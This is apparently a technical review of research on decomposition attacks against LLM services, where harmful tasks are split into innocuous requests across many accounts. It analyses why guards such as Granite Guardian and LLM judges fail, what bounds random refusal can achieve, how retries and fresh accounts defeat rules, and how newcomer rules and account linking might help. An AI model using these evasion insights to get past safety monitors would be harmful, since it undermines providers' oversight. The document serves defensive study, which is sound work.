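Granite Guardian blocked none of the attack requests or matched controls in the main evaluation, and only two of the 629 texts from the unseen families. This is not surprising, because it checks each request alone for harm, and the partial requests were meant to look harmless on their own. But it blocked about 3,600 of the 720,000 WildChat requests, nearly the full allowance.

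Some of those blocks may have been correct, given how much of WildChat other classifiers flag as toxic. If so, the BBR cap set Granite Guardian's threshold higher than it should have been. A lower threshold would have blocked more attack requests, but also more matched controls, and Granite Guardian's scores did not separate the two on these texts.

The test also used an older and smaller version, Granite Guardian 3.1 with 2 billion parameters. IBM Research (2026) released version 4.1 with 8 billion parameters in April, but it scores slightly lower overall than version 3.3 on general safety tests (0.79 against 0.81). IBM trained and tested the models only on English, while the matched controls span four language conditions. A multilingual guard might therefore score some controls more accurately, but that alone would not distinguish attackers from strangers.

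### Why there are two caps

If matched controls make up a share $m$ of benign traffic, the combined rate of benign refusals is

$$\text{benign denial} = m \times \mathrm{MCD} + (1-m) \times \mathrm{BBR}$$

With $m$ at 4.99%, one of the shares in the test, the lexical rule's main-evaluation figures imply that it refuses $0.0499 \times 1.320\%$, or about 0.066%, of all benign requests. Granite Guardian's imply $0.9501 \times 0.498\%$, or about 0.47%. Granite Guardian therefore refuses about seven times as many benign requests in total and blocks no attacks, yet it is admissible and the lexical rule is not. The caps are useful because they show whose requests are refused, but an admissible rule can still refuse too many benign requests for the protection it provides.

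The results for these two guards do not depend much on the exact caps. Sun and colleagues tried MCD caps from 0.25% to 10%, choosing new thresholds on the calibration families for each cap. At a cap of 10%, the best admissible ASR on the unseen families was still about 99%. The lexical rule achieved this while refusing only 0.658% of controls.

A threshold that worked on familiar tasks evidently transfers badly to new ones, but transfer is only part of the problem. Even when Sun and colleagues picked thresholds on the unseen families, the best rule they could adjust this way had an ASR of 96.29% at an MCD of 1%. That is close to the ASR of about 96.6% expected from refusing 1% of requests at random, given that the attacker sends an average of 3.45 requests per task in this cohort.

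### What the scores separate

A useful score can perform badly at a particular threshold, so Sun and colleagues also compared the scores themselves. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from another. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Requests for operations vs background | Attacker's original requests vs controls | Same comparison, template deleted |
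|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical rule | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.723 | 0.659 | 0.499 |
| Global similarity index, repaired | 0.782 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Clusters across accounts | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| Running history | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| LLM judge with task descriptions | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.519 |
| Ledger written by an LLM | 0.989 | 0.435 | 0.542 |
| Ledger based on known operations | not reported | 0.9999 | 0.512 |

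Five of the eight scores separated requests for protected operations from background requests with an AUROC between 0.969 and 0.989. Even counting words is enough, since a long specification for security code looks nothing like most conversations with ChatGPT. Granite Guardian did worse because requests for protected operations don't always sound harmful, and much of what sounds harmful in WildChat is unrelated to these tasks.

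Most scores also appeared to distinguish the attacker's original requests from the controls almost perfectly, because of a mistake in how the test was built. All 11,393 matched controls began with the same 162 characters, and none of the original requests did. A guard could therefore use the opening words to separate the two groups without learning anything about attackers.

The same flaw probably explains the lexical rule's one impressive result. In a separate check of whether the test could detect a working defence, the rule reduced ASR to 8.75% at one attempt while staying within the caps. Allowing the attacker a second attempt with a certified rewrite raised ASR to 98.75%. The rewrites came from the same pool as the controls and opened with the same template, so the rule could not easily detect them.

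Other tests of guards have had a similar problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, several of which contained only malicious or only benign texts. A classifier could do well on those by recognising which dataset a text came from. For one Llama model, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when the dataset under test was absent from training.

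Deleting the template brought every score close to chance. This is the best evidence in the test that the attacker's wording reveals nothing, because the result doesn't depend on the rotation. But it covers a narrow case. Sun and colleagues deleted all the background text that the template introduces, typically about 1,900 characters, and a closing line of instructions. This left mostly the specification of the operation, which the two kinds of request share by design. Deleting the background is reasonable if the attacker is careful, since an attacker can invent a respectable one. The comparison doesn't show whether the context that real users give would help a guard recognise them.

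The writing style of the model that produced a request could also distinguish attacks from controls. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in an earlier dataset by using the same models to write the benign and malicious pieces. In the newer test, most controls came from DeepSeek and the attack plans from Qwen. Sun and colleagues checked the effect with 347 controls written by the attacker's model. Both memoryless guards rated these less suspicious than the DeepSeek controls, with AUROCs of 0.265 for the lexical rule and 0.297 for Granite Guardian. The difference in style would help an attacker who wrote every request with that model.

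The template also caused a problem for four of the rules with memory, which use a language model as a judge. The judge received only the first 400 characters of a request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the main evaluation, that excerpt lay entirely inside the background block, so the judge scored the request without the part that asked for code. The repair changed the comparison of scores, but the ASR and MCD figures for these rules still come from the original runs. The 400-character limit may therefore partly explain their weak results.

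The judge was also small, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues had planned a run with a 35-billion-parameter model but dropped it because of the cost. They did test the larger model on 120 small sets of requests, asking whether each set completed a harmful task. Its AUROC was 0.758, and at a threshold that caught every set completing a harmful task, it wrongly flagged 48.3% of the rest.

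## One random draw for the whole campaign

The guards without memory did about as well as refusing requests at random, but some ways of refusing at random protect better than others. The earlier task had 200 matched controls, with 20 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C. If the service refuses each request independently with probability 1%, the attacker still gets all three operations about 97% of the time. Suppose the service instead makes one random draw before the campaign, with a 10% chance of refusing every request for A from then on and a 90% chance of refusing nothing. It still refuses an average of 2 of the 200 controls, or 1%, but the attacker's success rate drops to 90%.

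This rule can't identify the attacker either. It does better because it never uses a refusal on a task it has already stopped, and because fewer ordinary users want A than B or C. Sun and colleagues derive the best result any rule can achieve when it can't tell attackers from controls, first for an attacker who tries each operation once and then for one who retries.

### The limit for one attempt

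Let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched controls for operation $i$ of task $h$. Counting the attacker's own request, there are $c_{hi}+1$ requests for that operation. Role exchangeability means that each of these requests is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the service has seen and its random number $u$.

Under this condition, as in the test with rotated roles, a rule blocks attack requests and controls for the same operation at the same average rate. A rule that blocks the attacker's request with probability $P$ therefore blocks $c_{hi}P$ controls on average. With 20 controls for A, any rule that has a 10% chance of stopping the attacker at A also refuses two requests from other users on average.

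Let $d_h$ be the number of controls for the cheapest operation of task $h$, meaning the one with the fewest controls. Let $D$ be the sum of $d_h$ over all tasks, and let $B$ be the expected number of controls that the rule blocks in one campaign. Then

$$\text{minimum ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

ASR here is the success rate for the task the rule protects least. In the example above, $D = 20$ and $B = 2$, which gives 90%.

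To prove that no rule does better, let $P_{hi}$ be the probability that the rule blocks the attacker's request for operation $i$ of task $h$, and let $r_h$ be the probability that it blocks at least one of the attacker's requests for that task. The expected number of blocked controls for the task is

$$\sum_i c_{hi}P_{hi} \;\ge\; d_h\sum_i P_{hi} \;\ge\; d_h r_h$$

The left-hand step holds because every operation of the task has at least $d_h$ controls. The right-hand step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If every task has a success rate of at most $q$, then every $r_h$ is at least $1-q$. Summing over the tasks gives $B \ge D(1-q)$, so $q \ge 1 - B/D$.

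A simple rule reaches this limit. For each task, it picks the operation whose blocking would block the fewest controls, then makes one secret random draw for the whole campaign. With probability $B/D$ it blocks every request for the chosen operations, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Each task then fails with probability $B/D$, and the expected number of blocked controls is $D \times B/D = B$.

Independent refusals do worse partly because they sometimes block two operations of the same task, which harms more users without stopping anything further. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with 100 requests, eight of which an attacker needs. Refusing each request independently with probability 10% leaves an ASR of 43.05%. Refusing exactly ten of the 100, chosen at random, leaves 41.66%, because slightly fewer refusals fall on a task that another refusal has already blocked.

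### What the limit assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

- The attacker fixes its requests, their order and its accounts in advance and tries each operation only once.
- The listed operations are the only way to complete a task, so the attacker can't replace A with something else.
- Each request counts towards one operation of one task, and background requests supply no operation.
- Every operation has at least one matched control, and role exchangeability holds.
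- The service recognises the operations it wants to block and knows which operation of each task has the fewest controls.
- The service can make one secret draw per campaign, and $B$ is an average over such draws.

Some of these conditions may make the defender's position look worse than it is. If several tasks need the same operation, one refusal can disrupt all of them. When Sun and colleagues merged operations so that tasks shared 80% of them, the MCD required to stop every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

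Role exchangeability matters more. Suppose the service had some evidence about who the attacker is and could block attack requests $\rho$ times as often as controls for the same operation. The same reasoning would then give a limit of $1 - \rho B/D$. At $\rho = 3$, the ASR in the example would fall from 90% to 70% with no extra harm to ordinary users. Even fairly weak evidence would help a good deal if the attacker could not easily remove it.

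It is a strong assumption that the service knows which operation it can refuse with the least effect on controls. If it wrongly picks B, which has 80 controls, it can refuse B only 2.5% of the time. ASR is then 97.5%, slightly worse than if it refused 1% of all requests independently. To choose well, the service would need to know which harmful tasks attackers want to complete, which operations each task needs, and how many ordinary users want each operation.

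Making one draw per campaign is also hard because the service doesn't know when a campaign begins. If it makes a new draw every month, an attacker who finds A blocked in January can return in February. With a 10% chance of blocking each month, the attacker is blocked in both months only 1% of the time. To prevent this, the service has to keep the same draw for as long as the attacker is willing to wait.

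If the service makes the draw only once and keeps the result, an average MCD of 1% means little to its users. In the example, the service refuses either all 20 requests for A or none of them, so the MCD measured in any month is either 10% or zero. The service meets the cap only as an average over draws that it never makes.

### Two tasks, one draw or two

Suppose there are two tasks. The operation with the fewest controls has 3 in the first task and 2 in the second, so $D = 5$. If the provider will accept one wrongly blocked control per campaign on average, then $B = 1$ and the minimum ASR is $1 - 1/5$, or 80%.

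The service achieves this by making one random draw for both operations. With probability 0.2, it blocks all their requests, including the five controls, so the expected number of blocked controls is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Each task succeeds 80% of the time. Because both tasks succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 80%.

If the service draws separately for each task, also with probability 0.2, the expected cost is still $0.2 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1$, and each task still succeeds 80% of the time. But both tasks fail only $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of the time, so an attacker who needs only one of them has a 96% chance of success. With ten tasks, that chance would be above 99.9999%.

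However, the common draw gives the attacker an 80% chance of completing both tasks, compared with 64% for separate draws. The average number of completed tasks is 1.6 either way, so the two methods are equally good if every completed task adds equal damage. The common draw is better if completing one task already does most of the damage.

For that case, a third method does better than both. The service can use its whole budget on the task that takes the least budget to disrupt, by blocking the operation with two controls half the time. The other task then always succeeds, but the average ASR over the two tasks is 75%. Sun and colleagues treat this as a *fractional knapsack* problem, which is solved by filling a limited budget with the items that give the most value per unit of budget first.

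In the paper's main cohort of 91 tasks, the operations with the fewest matched controls for each task have 1,998 controls in total, out of 11,393. Reducing the worst-task ASR to zero therefore requires an MCD of 17.54%. At the 1% cap, $B$ is about 114 and the lowest possible worst-task ASR is about 94.3%. With the common draw that achieves this, the service refuses 17.54% of all matched controls in 5.7% of campaigns and none in the rest. If the aim is to reduce the average ASR instead, stopping the quarter of tasks with the fewest controls requires an MCD of 2.23%, and stopping the half with the fewest requires 5.76%.

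The formula carries over to other settings better than these numbers do. The control counts in this cohort reflect how many machine-written rewrites passed the tests, not how many people want each operation, and none is below ten. Refusing an operation would affect few ordinary users if hardly any of them needed it for a real task, but many if every operation were as common as reading a spreadsheet. Sun and colleagues' simulations agree closely with the formula, but they build in its assumptions, so they confirm the algebra without testing whether those assumptions describe real traffic.

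### Trying again

So far, the attacker has given up after one refusal. Suppose instead that the attacker tries up to five times, and that a rule blocks requests for A half the time, with a fresh draw for every request. All five attempts fail with probability $0.5^5$, about 3.1%, so the attacker gets A 96.9% of the time. If the rule treats B and C the same way, the attacker gets all three about 91% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who tries each operation once.

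More generally, if each attempt at operation $i$ independently succeeds with probability $r_i$ and the attacker may make $R$ attempts at each operation, the chance of completing the task is

$$\prod_i \left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right]$$

This approaches 1 as $R$ grows, unless some $r_i$ is zero. A fresh draw therefore only delays a patient attacker.

If the service instead draws once for A and applies the result to every request for A, the attacker has a 50% chance of getting A, however many times it tries. But an ordinary user who wants A would also have a 50% chance of never getting it, compared with 3.1% under fresh draws if they try five times. Under both rules, the chance of stopping the attacker equals the chance that an ordinary user who tries equally often goes without an answer.

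A persistent draw gives the same protection as fresh draws with fewer refusals. With fresh draws, the service refuses half of all requests for A to stop the attacker 3.1% of the time. With a persistent draw, it can stop the attacker equally often by blocking A with probability 3.1%. An ordinary user then sends one request 96.9% of the time and five requests 3.1% of the time, or 1.125 on average. The service refuses about 0.156 of these, or 13.9% of requests.

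### The limit with repeats

To state the best possible result with repeats, call one ordinary user's attempts to get one operation a *workflow*. It ends when the user gets an answer or receives $R$ refusals. The quantities are:

- $R$ is the maximum number of attempts, including the first, and is the same for attackers and ordinary users.
- $b$ is the share of requests from ordinary users who want these operations that the service refuses. Retries count as separate requests.
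- $d$ is the share of workflows that seek the cheapest operation of some task. It is what $D$ becomes when we count shares of workflows instead of controls.

The minimum ASR is then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{b}{d\,(R-(R-1)\,b)}\right)$$

All the earlier assumptions except the single attempt still apply, and two more are needed. The mix of workflows must stay constant over time. Role exchangeability must also still hold after each refusal, so an attacker and an ordinary user with the same history must be equally likely to rephrase, change accounts or give up.

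For the proof, let $x$ be the probability that the rule stops the task it protects least, and let $f$ be the share of workflows that never get an answer. By the argument for one attempt, $f \ge dx$. Every workflow that never gets an answer contains $R$ refusals, so the average number of refusals per workflow, $N$, is at least $Rf$, and hence at least $Rdx$. A workflow that ends with an answer contains one more request than it has refusals, while a workflow that fails contains only refusals. The average number of requests is therefore $1+N-f$, and

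$$b = \frac{N}{1+N-f} \;\ge\; \frac{Rdx}{1+(R-1)dx}$$

The last step uses $f \ge dx$ and then replaces $N$ with its smallest possible value, which minimizes the fraction. Solving for $x$ gives the limit. A persistent common draw reaches this limit. With probability $x$ it blocks every attempt at the chosen operations, and otherwise it allows everything. With $R = 1$, the limit reduces to $1-b/d$, the earlier result in terms of shares.

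The service could instead count each failed workflow once, no matter how many refusals it contains. Since $f \ge dx$, the probability of stopping the task can't exceed $f/d$, and the same persistent draw achieves this. The minimum ASR is then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{f}{d}\right)$$

which doesn't depend on $R$.

The two ways of counting can give very different impressions. The table uses $d = 0.0506$, a value from the simulations by Sun and colleagues. At this value, stopping every task would leave about 5% of workflows without an answer. The middle columns fix the share of refused requests at 1%, and the last two fix the share of failed workflows at 1%.

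| Attempts ($R$) | Minimum ASR at $b = 1\%$ | Failed workflows at $b = 1\%$ | Minimum ASR at $f = 1\%$ | Refused requests at $f = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.24% | 1.000% | 80.24% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 90.07% | 0.503% | 80.24% | 1.98% |
| 5 | 96.02% | 0.202% | 80.24% | 4.81% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 0.063% | 80.24% | 13.91% |

To see where the last column comes from, suppose ten out of 1,000 workflows fail. If each user in those ten tries once, the service refuses ten out of 1,000 requests. If each tries 16 times, it refuses 160 out of 1,150, or 13.9%, although the same ten people are left without an answer. A provider that limits refusals to 1% of requests must then use the rule less often, which leaves fewer people without an answer but also stops fewer attacks.

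### Do repeats remove every useful setting?

Sun and colleagues conclude that, for any fixed low rate of benign refusals, the attacker's success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even against an ideal defender. This is true if the fixed rate is the share of requests refused, but not if it is the share of workflows that fail. They derive formulas for both cases and describe them as two cost models for the same policies, but their abstract and conclusion don't mention that the result depends on which one is used.

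Counting workflows seems better for judging whether ordinary users can get their work done. Someone who receives 16 refusals is worse off than someone who receives one and gives up, but probably not 16 times worse off. Counting requests captures some annoyance, particularly for people who eventually get an answer after several refusals. A provider could reasonably report both.

Even when we count requests, a persistent rule blocks the attacker's sixteenth attempt as surely as its first. The rule weakens because ordinary users also retry, which raises the share of their requests that it refuses. If they give up after two attempts while the attacker makes 16, the rule can still hold ASR at 90.07% while refusing 1% of ordinary users' requests. The theorem gives 98.75% for $R = 16$ because it assumes that ordinary users are as persistent as the attacker.

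This helps the defender little, since an ASR of 80% or 90% still means that most attacks succeed. The defence in these examples is already so poor that repeats can't make it much worse. The choice of accounting matters more when the service can recognise regular users, because a rule may then start with a much lower ASR.

A persistent draw also requires the service to recognise every version of a request for A. If a user can reword the request so that the service doesn't connect it to A, the new version in effect gets a new draw. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the service has exact information about operations.

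Another possibility is to make repeated attempts expensive, for example by requiring a verified phone number for each account. But one number can often verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates from published phone verification prices that estimating the attacker's costs account by account overstates them by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

### The measured effect of one repeat

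The tests with real text show how badly a rule can perform when it fails to detect a rewording. After one repeat, ASR against the lexical rule rose from 8.75% to 98.75%. Sun and colleagues also tested a *prototype rule*, which compares each request with 365 stored requests, one for each operation, and keeps a ledger of the operations it has apparently released. ASR against this rule rose from zero to 98.88% after one repeat. After five attempts, ASR was 100% against both rules.

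These figures probably exaggerate the effect that repeated attempts generally have. The prototype rule's stored requests include the attacker's original requests from the evaluation tasks but none of the controls. A first attempt in the original wording therefore matches a stored request exactly, while a rewritten request doesn't. This would explain why the rule stopped every attack at one attempt while blocking no controls at four of the six control densities tested. The shared template likewise made the first attempt unusually easy for the lexical rule to recognise.

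The replay on unseen task families is a fairer test because it rotates the attacker's role among the wordings. The figures below are for the highest density of controls, with an attacker who uses a new account for each request.

| Rule | ASR, one attempt | ASR, two attempts | ASR, five attempts | MCD at one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 99.43% | 100% | 100% | 0.30% |
| LLM judge with task descriptions | 94.03% | 100% | 100% | 1.32% |
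| Prototype rule | 72.87% | 91.55% | 97.66% | 5.45% |
| Running history | 37.86% | 52.13% | 67.90% | 16.29% |

Of these four, only Granite Guardian stays within the caps, and it stops almost no attacks even when the attacker has only one attempt. The running-history rule blocked about 30% of attack requests, and these tasks need 3.45 requests on average. If the rule had decided each attempt independently, ASR would have been about 73% after two attempts and 99% after five. The actual rates were much lower, so its refusals must often have persisted when the attacker changed the wording. It therefore behaved partly like a persistent draw, but it also refused about one in six matched controls.

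### What a refusal tells each side

An ALLOW or BLOCK reply can help the attacker choose what to try next. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who adapted using only these replies reached a median attack success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't adapt.

The attacker knows what it wants, so it learns from a refusal that this attempt didn't work. The service learns nothing new from the refusal, because it made the decision itself. To improve its rule, the service would need to know whether it had stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

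Suppose one attacker and ten ordinary users ask for A. Before the service blocks a particular request, the probability that the request comes from the attacker is 1/11. Under role exchangeability, the probability is still 1/11 afterwards, because the service made its decision without any information about who the attacker is. The sender's next action doesn't change the probability either, since the assumptions require attackers and ordinary users to react to refusals in the same way. The service therefore can't learn which of its decisions were right by training on them, even if it has millions.

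In practice, attackers might react differently, and a service could test for this. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studies groups of accounts that collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. He proposes slowing down a suspicious group during randomly chosen weeks and checking whether related accounts become busier. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic should not line up with them.

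In simulations with real chat traffic and an artificial campaign of 50 accounts, the test detected the campaign in every run where the campaign moved its work to accounts that the service had not slowed down. It raised one false alarm in 120 runs without a campaign. But when Khilar added a legitimate team of 20 accounts that shared its work in the same way, the test flagged the team in 82% to 98% of runs. Moving work between accounts is evidence of coordination, and both attackers and ordinary teams may have good reason to coordinate.

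Khilar also proves a limit similar to the one for random refusals. Suppose that in 20% of weeks, a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like a campaign. A monitor that may raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks can then detect the campaign with a probability of at most $1\%/20\%$, or 5%. To detect more campaigns, it must also flag more of these ordinary groups.

The test with random slowdowns is a poor fit for decomposition attacks. It ran for twelve weeks and needed a steady flow of work that could move between accounts, but an attacker who needs only A, B and C may send three requests and never return.

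## Blocking newcomers, and what group labels are worth

If the service makes one random draw for the whole campaign, it treats every request for A alike, so blocking A denies it to all 20 ordinary users who want it. Account labels could spare most of them if ordinary users mostly return under accounts the service has seen before and the attacker sends each request from a new account. The service can then refuse A to newcomers and supply it to everyone else. Whether this works depends on how many ordinary users also look new.

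### The novelty rule

Sun and colleagues study this idea as a *novelty rule*. The service picks one necessary operation of each task in advance. While the rule is active, it blocks the first request for that operation from any visible group that the service hasn't seen before. One secret draw per campaign activates the rule with probability $L$. If $n$ is the MCD when the rule is always active, then

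$$\mathrm{MCD} = L \times n, \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = 1 - L$$

The equation for ASR assumes that the attacker uses a new group for each request and never tries twice. The attack then succeeds exactly when the rule is inactive. Substituting for $L$ gives $\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \mathrm{MCD}/n$, so at a 1% MCD, a service's protection depends only on $n$.

In the running example there are 200 matched controls, 20 of them for A. If one software company sends all 20 through a single account, the rule blocks only the first, so $n$ is 1/200, or 0.5%. At a 1% MCD, the service can then leave the rule on permanently, and ASR is zero. If 20 people with 20 new accounts send the same requests, $n$ is 10% and ASR is 90%, the same as for a draw that ignored the labels. With five accounts, $n$ is 2.5% and ASR is 60%.

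The labels can also change which operation the service should pick, because it needs to count new accounts rather than requests. C has 100 controls, five times as many as A, but if they all come from two company accounts, refusing C to newcomers blocks only those two accounts.

Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for their main cohort of 91 tasks and 11,393 controls. When all the controls for an operation share one stable group, the rule refuses one control per task, or 91 in total, and $n$ is 0.80%. When every control arrives in a new group, the labels don't help, and $n$ is 17.54%, the figure given earlier for stopping every task. At a 1% MCD, the attacker never succeeds with stable groups but succeeds 94.3% of the time with new ones, although the request texts are the same.

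Even in the stable case, the rule refuses 91 of the 1,998 requests for the chosen operations, or about one in 22. MCD is only 0.80% because the other 9,395 controls are for operations that the rule does not block. The stable case is also unrealistic, because it requires every ordinary request for a given piece of code to come from one recognisable source. But the share of requests refused falls as traffic grows. If the software company sends 1,000 requests for A instead of 20, the rule still refuses only one, so a service with many long-standing customers would be closer to the stable case than a new service would.

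### Groupings between the extremes

To see what happens in between, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,800 ways of grouping the controls. For 800 of these, they assigned controls to groups at random, on the condition that no ordinary user obtained every operation of a task. At a 1% MCD, the median ASR for these groupings was 80.24%, with a 5th percentile of 35.96% and a 95th percentile of 90.85%.

The other 1,000 groupings were coarser, with large groups that each lacked a necessary operation. According to the appendix, the median MCD needed to stop every attack under these groupings was only 0.0737%, and the 95th percentile was 1.561%. So in a typical case, the novelty rule either lets four in five attacks succeed or stops them all well within the cap, depending on how the researchers drew the groups.

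Sun and colleagues defined these groupings as test conditions and did not observe them in real traffic, so the percentiles don't show how likely a real service is to have a low or high $n$. A provider could estimate its own $n$ by counting how many requests for an operation come from new accounts, if it can recognise the operation.

The percentiles are also not limits on what a defender can achieve, because a rule that uses more of the history can do better than the novelty rule when ordinary groups repeat. In the one case with entirely new groups that was small enough to solve exactly, the novelty rule did as well as any rule could, even one with information about the future.

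None of the ten policies that Sun and colleagues tested on real text was a newcomer rule. In the replay on unseen task families with the most controls, each policy's results were the same under all four main groupings. So the tested guards did not use the signal that is most valuable according to the theory. Their failure is weak evidence against a newcomer rule, though such a rule would also have to recognise requests for A, which the theory assumes it does perfectly.

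### Repeated attempts

If newcomers can try again, the result depends on how one counts their refusals. Suppose the rule is always active in the stable case and everyone may make up to 16 attempts. The same 91 ordinary users fail, but they now receive $91 \times 16 = 1{,}456$ refusals. Total requests rise to 12,758, and the service refuses 11.4% of them. To reduce this share to 1%, the service can activate the rule only 7.9% of the time, and the attacker then succeeds 92.10% of the time. If everyone may make only two attempts, the attacker succeeds 37.09% of the time under the same 1% limit.

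The formula is the earlier one for repeats, with $n$ replacing the share of workflows that seek the cheapest operation. In the table, the share of refused requests is fixed at 1%, and every retry counts as a separate request. The values of $n$ for random groups are calculated from the reported ASR, and the figures for repeats with one decimal place are calculated from the formula.

| Grouping of ordinary requests | $n$ | ASR, one attempt | ASR, two attempts | ASR, sixteen attempts |
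|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable group per operation | 0.80% | 0% | 37.09% | 92.10% |
| Random groups, 5th percentile | 1.56% | 35.96% | 67.8% | 96.0% |
| Random groups, median | 5.06% | 80.24% | 90.07% | 98.75% |
| Random groups, 95th percentile | 10.9% | 90.85% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Every request in a new group | 17.54% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 99.6% |

If the service instead counts each failed workflow once, the penalty in the stable case is 0.80% however many attempts people make, and ASR stays at zero. How failures are counted mattered little when the defence was already poor, but here it determines whether an attacker nearly always succeeds or never does.

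Both ways of counting assume that the rule blocks all of a newcomer's attempts, which is a more serious problem for the defender. If it blocked only the first, the attacker could send the request again from the same account, which would no longer be new. The service therefore has to decide when an account stops being new. It could require a minimum age, a payment or a record of harmless requests, but an attacker can meet all of these requirements by preparing three accounts a few months ahead.

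In the experiments with attackers who learned from refusals, the best strategy was to use a new group for every request and send no harmless requests as cover. The guards in those experiments didn't penalise new accounts, so the attackers had no reason to use old ones. Attackers may not keep arriving as newcomers if a guard does penalise new accounts.

### How many people are behind the accounts?

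Researchers studied false identities long before LLMs. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an *entity*, such as a person or a computer, from an *identity*, which is all that others see of it. In a *Sybil attack*, one entity presents many identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file with several strangers in case one of them loses it. The copies give little protection if the strangers are all the same machine.

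Without an outside authority, two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, each might have to solve a puzzle that takes most of a computer's capacity. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- A machine with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest permitted machine can pass as $\rho$ machines.
- If the tests don't all take place at the same time, one machine can solve the puzzles in turn and pass as any number of machines.
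- If members can admit anyone for whom $q$ existing members vouch, a group with $q$ dishonest members can admit any number of false identities.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak machine can present a different identity to each set of $q$ members and have all of them accepted.

Douceur concludes that a large network can't prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to certify identities. Later work stayed close to this conclusion. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, about half of which either propose certification or describe the problem without offering a solution.

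An LLM provider is a central authority in that it issues the accounts. But it usually has no direct knowledge of the people who open them, and relies on telephone companies, banks or governments to tell them apart. Douceur warns that such evidence can fail when someone else changes the system it comes from. For example, one storage network relied on internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have removed much of the protection.

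Decomposition attacks are also harder to prevent than the attacks he had in mind. Subverting a peer-to-peer network takes a large share of its identities, so a test that limited everyone to three identities would be very useful there. The same test wouldn't stop a decomposition attack, because someone who wants A, B and C needs only three accounts, one for each.

### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model what happens when people can discard a bad reputation by changing their name. People meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the people. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

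If names were permanent, people could punish a cheater in the next round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If people can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. One remedy is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer cooperates, and the member cheats with some probability $q$.

To find the smallest $q$ that deters cheating, we can compare the gain with the loss, assuming a large population and few mistakes. Cheating gains 1. The cheater then stays for another round with probability $1-\alpha$ and has to play it as a newcomer. When members collect dues, a newcomer who meets an established member gets $-1$ instead of 1, a loss of 2. A newcomer who meets another newcomer loses 1, because an established member could have collected dues from that person. The two sides balance when

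$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,[2(1-\alpha)+\alpha] = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

In each round, a fraction $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of people are established members who meet a newcomer, and they cheat with probability $q$. Each time someone cheats, the total payoff falls by 1, so the average payoff is

$$1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)q = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

If 10% of people leave after each round, members must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the group gets 5.3% less than it could have with permanent names. Hardly anyone changes names on purpose because newcomers are treated this way, so nearly all the newcomers who are cheated are honest.

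Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable arrangement does much better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Established members must do better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to members. The novelty rule is wasteful by this standard, because a newcomer loses an answer and nobody gains one.

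The theory explains why honest newcomers are worse off when accounts are easy to create, but it gives little reason to expect that dues will stop a decomposition attack. In the model, people behave well to keep a valuable name. An attacker who needs A, B and C once has no use for a good reputation afterwards, and only has to meet the dues on three accounts.

A provider could charge that price openly as an entry fee, but people differ in what they can afford. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a newcomer can expect to stay for ten rounds, and money matters only a hundredth as much to the rich as to others. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and buying a new name. The poor can gain at most 10 from taking part, so they would stay away. A per-account fee high enough to matter to a well-funded attacker would likewise exclude most students.

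### Linking accounts

Providers can also try to discover which accounts belong together. In its February 2026 post about distillation, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI reported a similar problem that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

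Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their platforms.

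In the formal model, the group labels can already reflect addresses, metadata and timing. If the service used these better, it would merge groups it had treated as separate. Payment records and reports from other companies add evidence from outside the request log. If one card paid for the three accounts that asked for A, B and C, the service would have a good reason to treat the accounts as one group.

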